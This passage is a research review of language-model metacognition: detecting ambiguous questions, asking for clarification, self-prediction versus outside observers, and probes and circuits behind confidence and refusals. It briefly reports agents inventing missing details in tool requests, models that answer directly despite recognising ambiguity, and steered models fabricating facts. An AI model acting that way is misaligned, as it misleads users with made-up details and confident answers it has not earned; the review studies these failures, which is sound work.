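Much of this research uses AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues published in 2020. Annotators took naturally occurring questions and rewrote each ambiguous one as several specific questions, each with an answer. For instance, one rewrite of "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" specifies the NBA game. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that Min and colleagues found several plausible answers for over half of the questions.

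Many of these ambiguities are hard to see. Hou and colleagues cite Min and colleagues' observation that some become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Someone who knows of only one film called *Annie* will see nothing unclear in "Who played Annie?", and a model may likewise miss an ambiguity because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The two kinds of uncertainty are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the formula.

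AmbiEnt, a 2023 dataset by another group, applies the same idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Hou and colleagues cite both datasets as evidence that language models at the time could not reliably recognise or handle ambiguity.

Other researchers studied how models respond to unclear questions. CLAM, a method from 2022, prompts a model to decide whether a question is ambiguous, ask for clarification if so, and then answer. CLAMBER, a benchmark from 2024, sorts ambiguous requests into types and tests whether models can identify and clarify them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that models tested on CLAMBER struggled to ask good clarifying questions even when they had detected the ambiguity.

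### Comparing readings and comparing answers

Hou and colleagues estimated the terms of their formula by having a language model write clarifications of a question, such as "This country refers to the US" for a question about "this country". They appended each clarification to the question and sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5. They grouped answers with the same meaning, then measured how much the answers varied within each clarified version and how much they differed between versions (the mutual information). They treated questions with high mutual information as probably ambiguous.

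On 200 AmbigQA questions, this score separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model how confident it was that the question was ambiguous. When Hou and colleagues used the dataset's rewritten questions as clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898. Those rewrites come from the same annotation as the labels, so practical methods may not match this figure, but the gap suggests that finding the readings is the harder part. As a check, they also ran clarified questions through the procedure, and the estimated ambiguity dropped sharply, as it should.

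The result shows little about whether GPT-3.5 could notice its own competing readings, because GPT-4 wrote the clarifications behind the score of 0.717, with 16 similar questions as examples. On a second dataset, made up of unclear instructions, GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifications itself, and the method scored 0.813, against 0.579 for asking directly. But the ambiguities in that dataset were deliberately obvious, and an outside program still compared the answers and calculated the ambiguity.

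Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that this method's ambiguity estimate still depends on what the model knows. Suppose a model knows neither player's record and guesses 1998 whoever "he" is. Its answers agree across the two readings, so the mutual information is 0 and the ambiguity goes undetected. Conversely, a clear question can look ambiguous if two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different guesses. To support the objection, Nahum and colleagues kept the questions and clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, larger models gave better ambiguity estimates than smaller ones from the same family, by up to 0.042 in AUROC.

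Their alternative does without answers. A model lists clarifications, groups those that express the same reading, and estimates how plausible each reading is. The entropy of these plausibilities is the ambiguity score. The weighting is there for questions such as "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", where the US bill is a much likelier reading than the Canadian or Australian one. The AUROC scores on AmbigQA were:

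| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the question is ambiguous | 0.667 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Compare answers across clarifications | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| Compare the readings only | 0.715 | 0.659 | 0.635 |

The readings-only method averaged 0.633 across AmbigQA and two other benchmarks, one with questions about images and one with database queries. The better answer-based method averaged 0.609, and neither score is high. Claude and Llama did noticeably better when they had to write out the readings than when they only gave a verdict. But any reader could count the readings once they are written out, so the improvement is weak evidence that the models have access to an internal state.

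In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint, that tests involve too much interpretation before they measure ambiguity. A model that rephrases a question has to understand it first, and may settle on one reading in the process. They therefore used a program that swapped in dictionary synonyms, expanded "Who's" to "Who is", replaced "Who" with "Which person", or put "Hey so" in front of the question. If these edits made the answers diverge, the question was probably ambiguous.

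They tested this on three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On two sets of text questions, asking the models directly gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, and the mechanical edits gave 0.50 to 0.65. The gains were clearer on one set of questions about images, where the edits scored 0.75 to 0.79. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Nahum and colleagues, because the models here were smaller and each AmbigQA question came with a Wikipedia passage.

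### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

A system that recognises an unclear question can still fail to do anything about it. In the terms of the metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues, recognising the ambiguity is monitoring and asking the user about it is control. Su and Cardie tested both on the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, using ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, all of which have since had successors. In one task, the model classified each question as ambiguous or clear. In the other, it answered the question, and a separate model recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

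Most of the models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to, but they rarely sought clarification when answering. The Claude models did so most often, in up to about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions, and all the models nearly always gave a direct answer. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". They suggest that training rewards answers people find useful and so teaches models to hide what they have recognised, though comparing finished models can't test that explanation.

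The "knowing" is weaker than the detection rates suggest, because several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous when they had no supporting passages. A model that flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones has a $d'$ of only about 0.27. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions but around 90% of the clear ones. The "not showing" may be partly due to the task, since the experimenters had asked for an answer. Still, clarification was so rare (5% or less) that these models evidently did not treat it as a normal response to such a prompt.

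Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models better at answering questions, but no better at recognising ambiguous ones. It mostly made them more likely to call a question clear and even less likely to ask about it. Su and Cardie infer that the models took the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, instead of using them to find further readings. When explaining why a question was ambiguous, the models pointed to several people or things sharing a name more often than people did. They pointed less often to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle.

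Failing to ask is more serious when a model can act. *AgentAbstain* describes two relevant benchmarks. Noisy-ToolBench removes or garbles details in requests that require software tools, and agents tended to invent the missing details rather than ask for them. On ClarifyMT-Bench, ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on.

Making models ask clarifying questions more often is not enough to fix this. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies in conversations with a simulated user. On AmbigQA, a strategy built around clarification reduced the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Repeated clarifying questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and irrelevant ones from 0.02 to 0.91. To ask a useful question, a model has to identify which detail is missing, not just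 detect that something is unclear.

### Signals of ambiguity in the activations

A model's activations may carry information about a question's ambiguity even when the model answers without asking for clarification. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open models in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They had a language model such as GPT-4o make medical exam questions vaguer by leaving out clinical details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. They then trained a probe to distinguish the vague versions from the originals using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe's AUROC on test questions ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1, compared with 0.44 to 0.83 when the models were asked how ambiguous the questions were.

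A probe can score this well without finding anything specific to ambiguity. The vague versions contain less detail and come from a single rewriting procedure, and the probe may have learned to recognise either feature. It also worked on exam sets it had not seen in training, but GPT-4o had rewritten those in the same way. Liu, Li and colleagues state that the probe assesses only how a question is worded.

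They also tested whether the probe could improve answers. Whenever it flagged a vague question, they replaced it with the original version, as if a user had clarified it. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have triggered at least as many replacements. The experiment shows that the missing details help, but not how often the system would ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

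Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, went further by changing the signal they found. They tested three open models on questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, where the answer depends on a time or place. Probes distinguished the ambiguous questions from their specific rewrites with 91% to 97% accuracy. Much of the signal lay in just one "neuron" (a single coordinate of a layer's activation vector) in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out on both datasets.

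To test whether these neurons affected behaviour, Zhang and colleagues took 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that a model had answered directly, and shifted the neurons while it processed them again. The models now refused or asked for clarification on 12% to 52% of the questions. Shifting every coordinate in the layer raised this to 54% to 93%. The reverse shift made models answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had not answered directly before.

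It is less certain what the neurons represent. Zhang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a question, and a specific rewrite is usually longer than the original. If a neuron had a very large value at the first token and small values afterwards, its average would depend mainly on the number of tokens, so it would look like an ambiguity neuron in any dataset where the ambiguous questions are shorter. The signal was also strong in the first few layers, which would fit a simple property of the text. A classifier based on these neurons correctly treated about 89% to 98% of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions as clear, but this is evidence that the neurons track ambiguity only if those questions are as short and sparse as the ambiguous ones.

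The steering direction also mixes ambiguity with reluctance to answer, because it came from comparing ambiguous questions that the model held back from answering with clear questions that it answered. An increase in reluctance alone could therefore explain the result. Applying the same shift to clear questions, both ones the model can answer and ones that are too hard for it, could separate the two. A signal specific to ambiguity should make the model ask which reading the user means, rather than refuse or say that it doesn't know.

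Weak evidence suggests that ambiguity and ignorance leave partly different traces in a model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports training probes for general uncertainty on AmbigQA's ambiguity labels. These probes improved on a baseline in 8 settings, while probes trained on models made artificially less knowledgeable or less reliable improved on it in 11 of 12. If the two kinds of uncertainty shared a single signal, the choice of training data might be expected to matter less, but the two sets of training questions also differed in other ways.

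### A model's own competing readings

These studies show that models can classify questions as ambiguous, with varying success, and that their activations contain information that helps with this. None of them shows that a model monitors competing interpretations within itself. A proofreader can mark a sentence as ambiguous without ever being unsure of its meaning, and a model could do the same.

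The labels make this hard to avoid. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that AmbigQA defines ambiguity as a property of the question, not of a model's outputs. Some newer datasets replace the yes-or-no label with a distribution over answers. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes one built by counting how often each valid answer occurs alongside the question's keywords in large text corpora. This distribution is more detailed than a yes-or-no label, but it is also independent of any particular model by design.

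A model that has encountered only one film called *Annie* has no competing readings of "Who played Annie?", so it would describe its own state accurately if it reported finding only one. AmbigQA would count that report as an error. It would count the answer as correct if a model had simply learned to call every short question about a film role ambiguous, whatever was happening in its activations.

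A test of self-monitoring would have to compare a model's report with the readings that model was considering. Experimenters could estimate these by having the model answer the same question many times and sorting the answers by the reading each one assumes. They could then repeat this with several models and check whether each model's reports matched its own spread of readings better than the other models' spreads. Nahum and colleagues treated differences between answering models as contamination to remove, because they wanted to measure the question, but a study of self-monitoring would focus on those differences.

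The experiment would be stronger if researchers could change the balance between readings without changing the text. For example, they might steer a model towards one of the two cup winners, then ask whether it had considered anyone else. Zhang and colleagues came closest by altering activations while keeping the question the same. But they measured whether the model answered, refused or asked for clarification, and did not compare its reports with the readings it was considering.

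## Comparisons with outside observers: whether models know more about themselves than others could

Researchers test whether a model has privileged access to its own state by asking the model and an outsider the same question. The outsider may be a second language model, a group of models, or a simple classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. If the outsider does as well as the model, the model's success is no evidence of privileged access. But the tie doesn't prove that the model lacks such access, since two systems can reach the same answer in different ways.

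A model may do better than an outsider at predicting its own behaviour only because the outsider is less capable, has seen fewer examples, or behaves differently from the model. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over whether the comparison was fair to the outsider.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model had to imagine completing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and give the second character of its response. If it would have written "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". Models also had to predict whether they would produce an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

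Before fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two on six datasets that were new to both models but contained the same kinds of question as the training data.

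| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More data would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

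Two further results support the claim that the models used something beyond their training examples. The examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but after training, Llama's predictions also reflected how likely its other answers were. On one task, the average error in these probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training a different model on the same behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

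The ability was narrow. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

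Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would internally compute "Fuji", as it does when it completes the phrase, and then take the second letter. This would explain the failures, because a model can't compute a whole film review before producing its first word. It would also explain why the predictions changed to match GPT-4o's new behaviour, since a model that answers differently would also simulate a different answer.

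Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but point out that it requires no second-order representation. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would say takes the "u" from the word "Fuji" itself, and needs no record that it was about to say "Fuji". Similarly, a person asked for the second letter of France's capital thinks of Paris and says "a" without learning anything about their own mind.

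An outside model that predicts another by simulating it is also at a disadvantage. When GPT-4o tries to predict Llama's output, it tends to favour the completion it would produce itself, which is often wrong for Llama. The gap between self-prediction and prediction by others may therefore partly measure how differently the two models complete text.

### Outsiders that closely resemble the model

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove that difference. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one of them is grammatical. For sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, a model's direct preference is

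$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated a second preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of the two possible replies. They then measured how closely model A's replies followed A's own sentence probabilities, and how closely they followed those of every other model B.

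A model's replies might fit its own probabilities best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of each pair of models by correlating their direct preferences. If a model has privileged access, its replies should fit its own probabilities more closely than this similarity predicts.

They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including copies of the OLMo models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-copies or other models in its family. Only the probabilities of unrelated models were a worse match, with a correlation 0.03 lower. When the analysis accounted for measured similarity between models, a model's replies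 matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two next words, gave the same result on encyclopedia text, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

The similarity control is an improvement, but the result is narrower than the title suggests. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25, which left little room for a difference. The near-copies all came from one family of fairly small base models. A model can also judge which sentence is better English without consulting its own probabilities. The experiment shows that such judgements are a poor guide to those probabilities, but not that a model would fail if asked about the probabilities themselves. Song, Lederman and colleagues did ask models about their own state in their temperature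 experiment, and the models judged their own sentences no better than those of other models.

Neither study trained the models to report on themselves, so both are compatible with Binder and colleagues' finding that the advantage appears after training. Naphade and colleagues, however, found an advantage in models without such training. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of one's own reply, predicting one's decision in an ethical dilemma, and recognising which of five similar questions had led to a given response. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p = 0.021$). But this comparison used the average of the other models, most of which would differ considerably from the model being predicted, so those differences alone could produce the gap.

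A more informative test would repeat Binder and colleagues' training with near-copies of the model as outsiders, on questions that the copies answer differently. If the model still predicted itself better than a near-copy did, its advantage would be much less likely to come from a general difference in how the two complete text.

### Decision weights that nobody could guess

Experimenters can also give a model a trait that an outsider could not guess. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chose among options of one kind, such as condos or holidays, described by five numerical attributes. The experimenters gave each agent its own random weight between −100 and 100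 for every attribute, so one agent might care a great deal about floor area and mildly dislike old buildings. The models saw 5,000 choices that followed from these weights, but never saw the weights.

The training worked, as weights estimated from the models' later choices correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The experimenters then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices. The reports correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, and accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. Models without the training gave reports almost unrelated to the weights (0.10 and −0.01), which shows that common sense about buyers did not help.

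A second round of training, on examples of accurate self-reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents not included in those examples. It also improved reports on preferences the experimenters had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. This second improvement makes it less likely that the models were only repeating memorised answers.

These reports contain information that an observer of the conversation could not have. But while learning the choices, the model may also have stored a general fact, such as "this buyer dislikes old buildings", and retrieved it when asked, rather than observing a decision as it happened. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that their test concerns stable preferences rather than the processing behind a single answer. A second model trained on the same choices could presumably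 learn and report the same weights, so any system with that training would have the same advantage over an outside observer.

### Predicting labels computed from activations

Other experiments ask models about their activations, though indirectly. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues used sentences about everyday behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". For each sentence they took the model's activation vector $h$ and measured how far it pointed in a chosen direction $w$:

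$$\text{score} = w \cdot h$$

Ji-An and colleagues divided the scores into a high and a low group and labelled each sentence by its group. They showed the model a list of labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. In one version, $w$ came from a probe that distinguished right from wrong conduct. In another, it was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. Models could learn to predict the labels, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor their own activations.

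A direction for moral conduct divides the sentences by their moral content, so a model can notice, as any reader could, that all the sentences with one label describe bad behaviour, and continue the pattern. To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The new direction had no obvious meaning, but it still gave every sentence a definite label that depended on the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy then fell to near the majority-class baseline, the score for always choosing the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model gave similar results.

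For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, so the classifier had no information about word order. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the models' predictions. A simple summary of the words was therefore enough to predict the labels, although the labels came from activations.

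The random relabelling is a hard test. Even a model with good access to its activations would have to find one arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples, in a space with more dimensions than examples. The model's failure is therefore weak evidence that it lacks access. The controls do show that success on the original task did not require such access, which is all Singh and colleagues claim.

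Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used labels of a different kind in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models a question along with a false statement about it. One prompt, for instance, claims that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, when the answer known to be correct is Paris. To measure how strongly the model "held" each answer, they took its activations at every layer and every step of its reply, inserted them into a separate prompt that made the model describe their content, and checked whether the answer appeared. Belief dominance is the share of these checks in which it did:

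$$BD(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_i \sum_l \psi(h_i^l, b)$$

Here $g$ is the reply, $|g|$ its length in tokens, $L$ the number of layers and $b$ the answer in question. The function $\psi$ is 1 if the activation $h_i^l$, from step $i$ and layer $l$, yields a description containing $b$, and 0 otherwise. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the values into three groups and asked the models to predict the group after seeing 30 examples.

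Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the input embeddings of two names, either the subject and the false answer or the true and the false answer. It never saw the rest of the prompt, so it had no sign that the prompt contained a falsehood. Its accuracy compares with that of the models as follows:

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
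|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier: subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier: true and false answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

All three groups were equally common in the test questions, so guessing would score 0.33. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.47, and the classifiers between 0.48 and 0.54. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use a simple cue such as how common a name is, because models recall facts about common names more reliably.

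This comparison is less even than the one for principal components, since the classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30. A classifier with 30 examples might well have done worse than the models. But the extra examples only helped the classifier find a pattern already in the names, and a language model has already learned a lot about which names are common. The original result therefore can't show that the models monitored their activations.

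Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer. The models then predicted higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true one. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the two names would also change its estimate if someone disturbed its representation of one of them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the actual dominance while leaving the representations of the names alone, then checking whether the predictions change too.

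### Whether confidence is about the model or the question

A model's confidence could also reflect how hard a question is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues found a small self-specific effect: each of two trained models was about six points more confident on questions that it alone could answer. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for such an effect in 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. For each question, the model first answered yes or no to whether it could solve it without extra help, such as a reference passage or solution steps.

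Some models answer yes much more readily than others, which can hide their agreement about difficulty. For example, one model might answer yes to 90% of questions and another to 30%, all of which also got a yes from the first. The two could be ranking the questions identically, yet the ordinary correlation between their answers would be only 0.22. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model answers yes when a hidden, continuous level of confidence passes that model's own threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden levels agree. They then calculated how much of the variation a single shared factor could explain.

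One factor explained 55% of the variation in confidence on the general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, 48% on MMLU-Pro and 36% on the legal questions. A second factor explained 31% on the legal questions, so the description "a single dominant factor" fits the legal results less well. The mathematics and programming data did not fit the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

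Shared confidence does not by itself show a lack of self-knowledge, because the models also tend to fail the same questions. The more direct test asks whether the more confident of two models is also the one that does better. If $P$ is performance on a question and $C$ is confidence, the covariance between the two differences breaks down as follows:

$$\text{cov}(P_A - P_B,\; C_A - C_B) = \big[\text{cov}(P_A, C_A) + \text{cov}(P_B, C_B)\big] - \big[\text{cov}(P_A, C_B) + \text{cov}(P_B, C_A)\big]$$

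The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own performance, and the second measures how well it tracks the other model's. If confidence is equally informative about both models, the brackets cancel. Moran and Whiting made the same comparison using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, instead of covariance. The average $\tau$ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on a set of competition mathematics problems they call MathBench. A $\tau$ of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

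These small values were statistically significant, but Moran and Whiting attribute them to differences in overall accuracy between the models. As an extreme case, they consider a model B that refuses every question and always says that it cannot answer. Its performance and confidence never vary, so every term that involves B is zero. Only $\text{cov}(P_A, C_A)$ remains, and it is positive even if A's confidence reflects only which questions are generally hard. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared everywhere except on MathBench, where it was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model (median $\tau$ 0.129). The reasoning models had often started solving the problem when asked whether they could, and based their answer on the attempt. An outside observer who read the attempt would learn as much.

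In a separate analysis, Moran and Whiting took a typical model for each set of questions, or two for SQuAD, and asked it about its confidence 20 times. They compared the share of yes answers with the average answer of all the models, and with a simple classifier that had learned to predict correctness from surface features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence. The figures are AUROC scores for predicting whether the model's answer was right:

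| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
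| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average was better than the model's own confidence in every case but one, where they were practically equal. The classifier's large lead on the legal questions suggests the reasoning contained information that the model did not use in its verdict, though the classifier had the benefit of training on which answers were right.

None of this rules out that a model's confidence contains a little information that only it has. An average over 20 models can still beat that confidence because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual answers. Suppose the average has an AUROC of 0.75, and a model also has independent information about itself that would score 0.58 alone. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, combining them perfectly would raise the AUROC only to about 0.76. A gain that small would be easy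 to miss with 1,000 questions.

Single yes-or-no answers make a small self-specific part even harder to detect, because a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes. Moran and Whiting's evidence is stronger against using confidence to choose which of two equally good models should answer a question. Researchers could look for a self-specific part by asking for graded confidence, using the confidence of all the other models to predict which questions each model answers correctly, and testing whether adding the model's own confidence improves the prediction on new questions.

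## Measurements inside the model: where uncertainty is represented and what reports draw on

Comparisons with outside observers show how informative a model's confidence is, but not where that confidence comes from. A rating of 80% could reflect something the model computed while answering, or a judgement it made only when asked for the rating. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for activations that represent uncertainty, then change those activations and see whether the rating changes too.

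### Training a probe for correctness

To train a correctness probe, a researcher asks a model many questions, grades the answers and saves one activation vector $h$ per question, always from the same layer and token position. The last token of the question is a natural choice for predicting an answer the model has yet to give. The probe turns the vector into an estimated chance that the answer is right:

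$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until $\hat{p}$ is high for questions the model got right and low for those it got wrong.

The researcher must then test the probe on new questions, because the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, enough for a probe to classify 1,000 training questions perfectly even if their labels were random. A harder test is to apply the same probe to questions on a different subject, where the quirks of the training questions no longer help.

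Even if a probe passes both tests, the model's later layers may never use the direction $w$. For example, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the activations at two tokens in the middle of the prompt. But steering the model at those tokens did not change its stated confidence.

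Like stated confidence, a correctness probe may reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. A useful control would be to train a second probe on another model's activations and test whether it predicts the first model's mistakes equally well.

### How far probes beat stated confidence

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe, a classifier that distinguished true from false statements by a model's activations. According to Kumaran and colleagues, it was right 60–80% of the time, worked across topics and did better than methods based on output probabilities, which also depend on sentence length and on how common the words are. A year later, Ji and colleagues used activations to estimate a model's risk of inventing an answer. Their probe was 84% accurate, according to *Knowing Before Speaking* (Kim, 2026).

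In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado et al. (2025) trained probes to predict whether open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly, using activations from after the question but before the first token of the answer. A direction learned from trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the confidence the models stated in advance. It worked less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning, perhaps because success at a calculation depends on steps the model has not yet taken, whereas it may retrieve a fact before it starts to answer.

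The size of the gap between probes and stated confidence varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, cites earlier work in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a similar gap using the probabilities of the answer options instead of probes. In four models, including GPT-4o, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

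But the gap can also be small. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence on trivia questions scored 0.71, and the average log-probability of its answer tokens scored 0.75. In Cacioli's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence did as well as the best of these probes, though on different questions. Most of the evidence that models contain much better information than they report therefore comes from open models, many of them small.

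### Familiar names and the default refusal

Researchers know more about one internal signal, which tracks whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Some features were active on known names and others on unknown names, across all four categories.

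Ferrando and colleagues added these features to the model's activations to test whether they affected its behaviour. The feature for unknown names made the model refuse questions about entities it knew. The feature for known names made it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the assistant, which suggests that post-training had reused an existing signal.

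Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features lead to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that represent "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves them active, so the model outputs a refusal when asked which sport he plays. "Michael Jordan" activates features for familiar entities, which suppress the "can't answer" features, while other features retrieve the connection with basketball, which the model gives as its answer.

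Errors can occur when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers think his name suppressed the refusal even though the model had no suitable title. Interventions supported this explanation. Activating the familiarity features during the question about Batkin made the model claim that he played chess, and weakening them during the question about Karpathy made it decline to answer.

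Lindsey cautions that this circuit works separately from the one that recalls the facts. The model may therefore be relying on a general picture of what it knows, learned in training, rather than checking whether it has retrieved the fact this time. The Karpathy error is consistent with that. The two processes are not completely separate, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the feature for unknown names interferes with the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity. But that finding shows recognition affecting recall, whereas monitoring would require the result of the recall to affect the refusal. An experimenter could test for monitoring by blocking the retrieval of "basketball" while leaving the recognition of Jordan's name intact. If the model monitors its recall, it should then return to refusing.

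### When a model forms its stated confidence

Confidence ratings may not rely on the same circuit. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt containing a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a newline, and then instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, where the model had to name a class.

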